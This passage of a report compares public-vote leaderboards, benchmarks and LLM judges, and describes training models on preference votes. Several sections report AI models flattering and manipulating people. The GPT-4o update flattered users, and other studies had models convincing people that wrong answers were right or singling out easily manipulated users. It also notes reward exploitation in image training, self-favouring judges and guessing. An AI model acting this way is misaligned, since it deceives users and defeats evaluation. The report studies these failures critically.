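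After the first round of training, the team examined 205 failures and found two common ways the model had exploited the reward. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images look like photographs when the user wanted an illustration. In the next round, an image with either fault lost any positive reward for being attractive. With Google's Gemini as the judge, images from this method won 63% of comparisons with the original model, compared with 53% when the team instead gave extra reward to images without the faults.

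The final step averaged the parameter changes from the two rounds. In live votes on Arena, this version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the original. That 69-point lead is much too large to be due to chance and corresponds to winning about 60% of head-to-head votes. Ideogram-4 rose from 1204 to 1224 after the first round alone. That gain is only slightly larger than its margin of error and corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against the original.

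More votes produced a better reward model, but each additional vote helped less. The table shows how often the trained FLUX.2-dev beat the original after the first round, with Gemini again as the judge.

| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first 100,000 votes account for most of the improvement, so a public collection of that size could already be valuable. With 1,000 test prompts, chance could explain the difference between the last two rows. The team also ran each experiment only once.

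An older public reward model, PickScore, did nearly as well. When Gemini judged, the final version trained with Arena's reward model beat the original in 66% of comparisons, and the PickScore version beat it in 63%. When GPT-5.4 judged, the PickScore version did better, beating the original in 62% of comparisons compared with 57% for the Arena version. The checklists and the method of combining rewards may therefore matter as much as having millions of private votes.

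### Training for particular groups

A model can learn a group's preferences only if the data include answers that the group would choose. Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, the dataset that links ratings to rater profiles. They tried to train two Llama models towards traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values, using DPO and other methods. For each set of answers, an LLM judge picked the one that best fitted the target value.

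Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely improved the models' fit to the target, and their win rates stayed close to 50%. Win rates rose to around 70–90% when a single model wrote deliberately varied answers instead. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that the models could learn the judge's choices, but not that people with traditional values would prefer the new answers.

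Zhang and colleagues used varied answers of this kind in the Community Alignment dataset, and other researchers have since trained on it. *PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) built a separate model for each of the dataset's five countries, first fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the chosen answers and then applying DPO to pairs with added explanations of why someone might prefer each answer. These explanations were based on theories of personality, culture and morality.

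The resulting models matched survey responses and cultural norms in their countries better than the best alternative did, by a relative 8.59% on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the stronger alternatives, averaged about 0.63 on a scale up to 1, so the improvement is roughly 0.05. This improvement comes from the votes and the explanations together. Another language model wrote the explanations after seeing which answer had won, so they are plausible reasons rather than the voters' own.

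Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, argue that votes on ordinary assistant answers are a poor source of information about values. They turned responses from a large international survey into about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs. Models trained on these pairs matched countries' cultural profiles more closely than several alternatives, including a model trained on Community Alignment, with errors up to 27.7% lower. But Community Alignment has no participants from three of the five test countries (Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe), so the comparison partly shows the value of covering more countries.

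### Training for one person, or choosing a model for one prompt

Developers can also try to learn what an individual likes. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a new user who votes on 40 pairs of answers. These votes captured 58% of the possible benefit of knowing the user's tastes in addition to the prompt.

The simplest way to use this knowledge was to describe the user's tastes in the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adapted answers won 68% of comparisons with the model's ordinary ones. Choosing among answers from ten models had a slightly lower win rate, 65%, and requires generating all ten answers every time. However, 42% of the gain from the instructions depended on how much users value links, so the gain may not carry over to answers where links are of little use.

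Choosing a model before it has written anything is much harder, partly because the same model can write a good answer on one attempt and a mediocre one on the next. A system that knew only the prompt won 50% of comparisons with always using Gemini, no better than chance. Adding the user's 40 votes raised this to 54%. All these win rates are predictions from the researchers' own model of voters, and no new votes have confirmed them.

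In *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, Roy, Ren and Yu (2026) studied how to choose a model for each prompt when votes are expensive. Their method uses the prompt, earlier votes and remaining uncertainty to decide which two models to compare next. Chiang and colleagues had proposed a similar idea for ranking models overall, but Roy, Ren and Yu aim to minimise regret, the average difference in score between the best model for each prompt and the one the system picks. Their method also corrects for cases where the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, such as circular preferences. In tests on three sets of model comparisons, it found the best models with fewer votes than random pairing.

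Arena sells this kind of choice as a product. In October 2026, it released a version of its Max router for agent tasks and reported that the router performs as well as leading models at 37% lower cost.

Predicting whether a personalised answer will please someone is still hard. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained for this purpose correlated only about 0.3 with human ratings. These models were small, but strong LLM judges did about as well. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how well any single reward model can do.

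### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of training on approval involved ratings collected inside a product, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In its explanation of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, but it didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

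OpenAI had also tested the update with a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Because people's approval had also helped to train the model, the user test was likely to miss flaws that came from training on approval.

Later research supports the idea that people reward flattery even when it harms them. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would be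 rewarding flattery, though the study didn't train any models on them.

Two experiments from 2024 had already shown how training on proxies for human approval can go wrong. Wen and colleagues trained models with automatic rewards, either from reward models built on existing data or from simple tests of program code. People who had only a few minutes for each answer judged the models' work before and after training. The trained models were better at convincing these people that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest, so an average approval rate would hardly show the problem.

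Pairwise votes differ somewhat from a thumbs-up because the voter sees an alternative. A tenant comparing two letters may notice that one is flattering and the other frank. But if the tenant prefers the flattering one, a reward model trained on the votes will still learn that preference.

### When voters train and rank the same model

Suppose Arena's voters slightly overrate long letters. A reward model learns this preference from their votes, and a developer uses it to train a new model, which then writes longer letters. New visitors prefer them, so the model's Arena score rises. Every vote is honest, and a search for test questions in the training data would find no problem because the model has memorised nothing. The higher score correctly predicts what Arena's voters will like, but it is no longer good evidence that the letters are better for anyone else.

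In Ban and colleagues' work, the votes behind the reward model, the training prompts and the final ranking all came from Arena's users. The 69-point gain was measured on new votes, so it isn't a result of memorisation, but it could partly come from habits that please these users in particular.

Testing a reward model on people whose judgements it wasn't trained on can reveal part of the problem. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models trained on judgements from 85% of PRISM's participants in each country and tested on those from the other 15%. A reward model can't do well on this test simply by learning the habits of individuals, but it can still learn habits that PRISM's participants share.

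A stricter test would use voters from another platform. If a model trained on Arena votes beats its earlier version in 60% of battles on Arena and 59% on Compar:IA, the improvement is probably general. If it wins only 51% on Compar:IA, it may have learned mainly what Arena's voters like, or the training may have helped more in English than in French. Running the test in both languages with each group of voters would distinguish between these explanations.

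Developers can also leave one type of task, such as legal letters, out of the training data, then ask people to compare letters from the old and new models. A lawyer could check the statutes cited in the same letters. If the new model wins more votes but makes more legal errors, the training has taught it to please people who can't spot the errors.

Predicted votes, such as Arena's AutoEvals, make evaluation more circular. A model trained on many of the same votes as an AutoEval's reward models may score well on it because both have learned the same quirks. Later human votes are a partial check, since they would expose such a quirk only if voters don't share it.

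Training on a reward that does not come from votes avoids much of this problem. In November 2026, Arena reported that a model gained 50 Arena points from training with feedback from AI agents that tried out the applications it built. The reward came only from these interactions, so the gain did not come from training on voters' choices.

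## Where votes and test scores agree and disagree

Studies that compare votes and test scores on the same models usually find similar rankings, but how similar depends heavily on which models they include. Votes and test scores can also move in opposite directions. Training one model on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on Arena-style prompts but slightly lowered its exam score.

### Measuring how well two rankings agree

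Suppose voters rank five models in the order A, B, C, D, E, while a test ranks them B, D, A, E, C.

| Model | Rank by votes | Rank by test | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The most common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. For n models without ties, the formula is:

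ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here, Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6 × 14/120 = 0.30. Kendall's τ compares the order of each pair of models. The two rankings order six of the ten pairs the same way and four the opposite way, so τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.20.

Five much weaker models are now added to the example. Both rankings put them at the bottom, but disagree about their order in the same way as for the first five. The sum of squared differences doubles to 28, yet ρ rises to 0.83. The rankings of the best five models agree no better than before, and the increase comes entirely from the easy comparisons between strong and weak models. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore little help to someone choosing among the best few. Those models are also so close that random error in either measure can change their order.

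*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares how five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, rank in a set of dialogue games with how they rank in four other evaluations. Kendall's τ was 0.60 with Arena's votes, 0.40 with the science test GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of web research. Five models form only ten pairs, so each difference of 0.20 amounts to a single pair changing order. The paper treats these figures as descriptive.

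### What the studies found

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four Llama 2 chat models on 160 benchmarks and in human evaluations. They paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5, using 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a scale from 1 to 7.

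Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human judgements. The researchers also used the benchmark scores of three models to predict people's ratings of the fourth, and the predictions were mostly close. But the four models are different sizes of the same design, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Almost any two measures that improve with size would agree on them, so the predictions may reflect little more than the effect of size on both scores and ratings. Two unrelated rankings of four models would also match perfectly one time in 24 by chance. The researchers caution that results from such a small sample may not generalise.

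White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) tested a more varied set of models in *LiveBench*. Scores on their regularly updated test had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena scores, but some models did noticeably better on one than on the other. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better in the votes, and the researchers suspect this was because people liked their style.

Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much the agreement between votes and test scores depends on the test. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French Compar:IA votes with several benchmarks. In the RSI Arena study, Huang and colleagues compared ten models that AI agents had trained from the same base model. The table gives Spearman correlations between test scores and votes before any correction for style.

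| Test | Content | Compar:IA (number of models) | RSI Arena (ten models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Real users' requests, with an LLM judge | – | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult Arena prompts, with an LLM judge | – | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 0.75 (32) | 0.77 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 0.70 (13) | – |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.41 (12) | 0.82 |
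| LiveBench | Renewed questions in six areas | 0.42 (17) | – |
| Aider Polyglot | Programming in several languages | 0.38 (10) | – |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | – | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | – | −0.30 |

With ten models, a correlation must be above about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so many of these figures are rough. SciCode's correlation is twice as high in one study as in the other. LiveBench's 0.42 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.75, but even the top of that range is well below the 0.91 found in 2024. The voters, their language and the models all changed between the two measurements, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

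Scores on GPQA, a science exam, predicted the French votes on Compar:IA almost as well as Arena's public votes did. The correlation between the Compar:IA and Arena rankings was only 0.79 across 49 models.

### Where they agree least

Huang and colleagues also combined 12 of their benchmarks into one measure. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained base model and NVIDIA's own finished assistant a model had closed, then took the median of the 12 results. This measure had a correlation of 0.73 with the votes, much higher than the correlation for either mathematics competition.

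The model with the best AIME score answered 66.7% of the questions correctly but ranked eighth of ten with voters. NVIDIA's assistant, with its reasoning mode off, scored 21.7%. The top scorer had learned to reason at length before answering. In 8.6% of its answers to voters, it ran out of space while reasoning, and the platform had to ask it for a final answer. Reasoning at length can therefore help in a competition but put people off. However, AIME has only 30 questions, and the higher figure for FrontierMath suggests that votes and mathematics tests don't always disagree.

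Some disagreement comes from scoring rules. One model scored 2.3% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing. This was because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required final line, though a person would have read them anyway.

Agreement also depends on the mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues found that even when rankings came from Arena votes on a single topic, their correlation with the overall ranking ranged from 0.60 for data analysis to over 0.93 for home maintenance. A test of data analysis could therefore disagree with the overall vote simply because few voters ask for it. On mathematics prompts, both answers were correct in 67% of the cases they studied. A test would have given both models the same mark in those cases, but voters still picked a winner in 56% of them.

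Safety is the clearest exception to the general agreement. In the Llama 2 study, human judgements on safety and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers tended to go against the benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to provoke, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor. They also found almost no correlation between human judgements and benchmark scores for help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, or for open questions. In RSI Arena, the model that voters ranked second of ten gave much more useful help with harmful requests than the base model, scoring 34.4 compared with 16.9 on a test where lower is safer.

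Two measures can also rank models similarly even when improvement on one doesn't predict improvement on the other. The agents later used the votes to train their models further. Eight of the ten models got closer to NVIDIA's assistant in the style-adjusted votes, but changes in votes had no clear link to changes in benchmark scores (correlation of −0.19).

### Arena-Hard and its 98.6%

Arena-Hard combines the two methods by having an LLM judge compare models' answers to a fixed set of prompts written by the public. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. They used GPT-4-Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring expert knowledge. They kept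 only prompts with at least six of these qualities, dropped topics with a low average score, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

Arena-Hard scores a model by having GPT-4-Turbo compare the model's 500 answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The judge first writes its own answer to each prompt, then rates which of the two answers is better and by how much. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, so that position can't favour either model. Filtering the prompts matters a great deal. In one comparison, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, while two random sets of 500 Arena prompts had correlations of only 0.65 and 0.73.

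The reported 98.6% is a Spearman correlation across 20 models from April 2024, ranging from Vicuna and Llama 2 to GPT-4-Turbo. The human ranking used only votes on hard English prompts, and the researchers applied style control to both rankings. Kendall's τ was 0.937, so the two rankings ordered six of the 190 model pairs differently. With all English votes and no style control, the Spearman correlation was 0.932 and 19 pairs were ordered differently.

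This is good evidence that the judge could reproduce the broad order of models at the time for $20 per model. It doesn't show that Arena-Hard can separate closely ranked models. The older MT-Bench, for example, had a correlation of 0.90 with the votes but could confidently separate only 22.6% of model pairs. The result also doesn't show that the judge would agree with voters on a single answer, in another language or about later models.

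*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports much weaker agreement for rankings that, like Arena-Hard's, compare every model with one fixed opponent. Across different choices of opponent, these rankings had an average τ of 0.48 with Arena's text ranking, so about 74% of pairs were in the same order. Their average τ was 0.90 with a ranking in which the judge compared all the models with each other, so most of the disagreement with Arena came from differences between the judge and the voters rather than from using a single opponent.

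### What LLM judges get wrong

The choice of judge can change how closely benchmark scores match the votes. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, the correlation with the English votes fell from 0.93 to 0.77. It was 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.965 with GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini combined.

Judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the same instruction lowered the score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. Voters like long answers too, and in RSI Arena a model's median answer length correlated with its rating at 0.78. Part of the close match between WildBench and the votes may therefore arise because the judge and the voters both favor long answers, and a high correlation can't reveal a bias they share.

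Model judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, OpenAI's models ranked an average of 0.6 places higher than in the votes and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower, though these differences are small and come from only nine models. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, had both people and OpenAI's model Sol grade 17 models. The same three models came top either way, but Sol ranked itself higher than people did. The paper leaves open whether this was self-preference. Sol was also stricter, at least with the winner, Claude Fable 5, which got 72.3% from people and 62.0% from Sol, so scores from a model judge and from people are not interchangeable.

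LLM judges can also be wrong. White and colleagues cite an Arena-Hard question on which GPT-4 rejected a correct program. Their preliminary experiments suggest that a model that struggles to solve a hard mathematics or logic problem also struggles to recognise a correct solution, so LLM judges are least reliable on the problems that best separate strong models.

### Would voters notice a guess?

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. The company also reports a model's wrong answers as a percentage of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. In late October 2026, this rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly would give wrong answers to about 24% of all questions if its rate were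 59%, and to fewer than 2% if its rate were 4%.

On Arena's text leaderboard in early September, by contrast, only 15 points separated the top ten models. Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 on 25 September and Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, so that list can't show which of these newer models voters prefer, but it does show how small the gaps at the top usually are.

A rough calculation suggests that even a large difference in guessing would hardly affect such a ranking. In RSI Arena, about 13% of the questions that could be sorted by type asked for facts. Suppose that two otherwise equal models can't answer a fifth of those, or 2.6% of all prompts, and that one guesses on 59% of the prompts it can't answer and the other on 4%. In about 1.5% of battles, the first would guess and the second would say it didn't know. If voters always caught the guess, the cautious model would win 50.7% of all votes,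 a lead of about 5 points. If they never caught it and always preferred an answer to none, the guesser would lead by 5 points. If they caught half the guesses, the two effects would cancel out.

Voters in RSI Arena did not seem to penalise guessing much. Before style control, they ranked NVIDIA's own assistant first, although it scored lower than all ten agent-trained models on AA-Omniscience, which deducts marks for wrong answers. This evidence comes from only one model, and after style control it was level with the best of the ten.

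### Cost, time and other differences

Li and colleagues report that GPQA's roughly 500 questions cost more than $120,000 to write, while selecting Arena-Hard's prompts cost about $500. They describe the cost of Chatbot Arena's votes only as "very high", with more than 10,000 prompts per model.

Collecting votes also takes longer than running a test. Arena added Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 to the text leaderboard on 2 September 2026, and their margins of error that week were 9 and 11 points. The margin for Claude Opus 5, which Arena had added on 27 July, had narrowed to 5 points by then. A model can therefore get a first score within days of its release, but a reasonably precise one may take about six weeks.

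| | Fixed test with an answer key | Fixed prompts with an LLM judge | Public vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Correct answers | Answers a judging model prefers | Answers people prefer |
| Who sets the questions | The test's authors | The public, after filtering | The public |
| Cost | Over $120,000 to write GPQA; running it costs far less (Li and colleagues) | About $500 for the prompts, then $20 per model (Li and colleagues) | Very high (Li and colleagues) |
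| Time to a stable score | One run | One run | Days for ±10 points, about six weeks for ±5 (Arena's dates and margins) |
| Reproducibility | High if the model stays available | High if the model and judge stay available | Others can repeat the calculation on released votes, but not the votes themselves |
| Comparability over time | Good while the questions stay the same, until saturation | Good while the prompts, judge and opponent stay the same | Limited, because prompts, voters and opponents change |
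| Exposure to contamination | High if the questions are public | High if the prompts are public | Lower, though prompts recur and developers train on votes |
| Exposure to selection and style effects | Developers can pick the best version; style matters little | Developers can pick the best version; judges reward length | Developers can pick the best version; voters reward length and formatting |
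| Coverage of safety and factual accuracy | Good only for what the test covers | Limited by what the judge notices | Weak, because voters miss errors and few prompts test safety |

White and colleagues' results suggest that updating a test's questions need not change its ranking much. After each of LiveBench's first two updates, the new ranking correlated above 0.997 with the previous one, although average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates because the questions had become harder.

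### Choosing a model for patient letters

Suppose a hospital wants a model to turn doctors' discharge notes into letters that patients can understand. Each letter must give the right doses, include every warning and invent nothing.

Medical exams can rule out weak models, but they mostly test recall, and the facts for a letter are already in the notes. The guessing rate on AA-Omniscience is more relevant, because if a note leaves out the date of the next appointment, the model should say so instead of making one up. But filling a gap in a letter is a different task from answering a factual question, so a high rate is a reason to test the model carefully rather than reject it outright.

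Public votes help in judging a model's tone and clarity. A hospital choosing a model to explain treatment to patients should look at votes on writing tasks in its patients' language, with and without style control, and ignore gaps of a few points. This might narrow the choice to two models, but the votes don't show whether either gets doses right, because few voters are patients reading about their own treatment and none has the doctor's notes.

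The hospital therefore needs its own test. Staff could write 200 fictional notes, some with similarly named medicines or missing dates, and keep them private. A pharmacist would check every letter against its note without knowing which model wrote the letter. Patients would then compare the two letters for each note. An LLM judge from a company that made neither model could look for missing warnings, as long as the pharmacist still reads every letter.

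Suppose patients prefer X's letter for 120 of the 200 notes, but X makes a serious error in eight letters and Y in one. If the models were equally accurate, chance would produce a split in errors at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. The hospital should choose Y and try to improve its style, which is usually easier to fix than accuracy. Telling a model not to make mistakes with doses is much less reliable than telling it to change its formatting. In Li and colleagues' experiments, telling Llama 3.1 70B never to use formatting cut its use of bold text by more than 80%.

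Staff would still have to check the letters before sending them. Even if Y had made no errors, 200 letters would be too few to rule out an error rate of 1.5%, which is 300 faulty letters a year for a hospital that sends 20,000. When the developer releases a new version of Y, the hospital can test it on the same 200 notes before switching.
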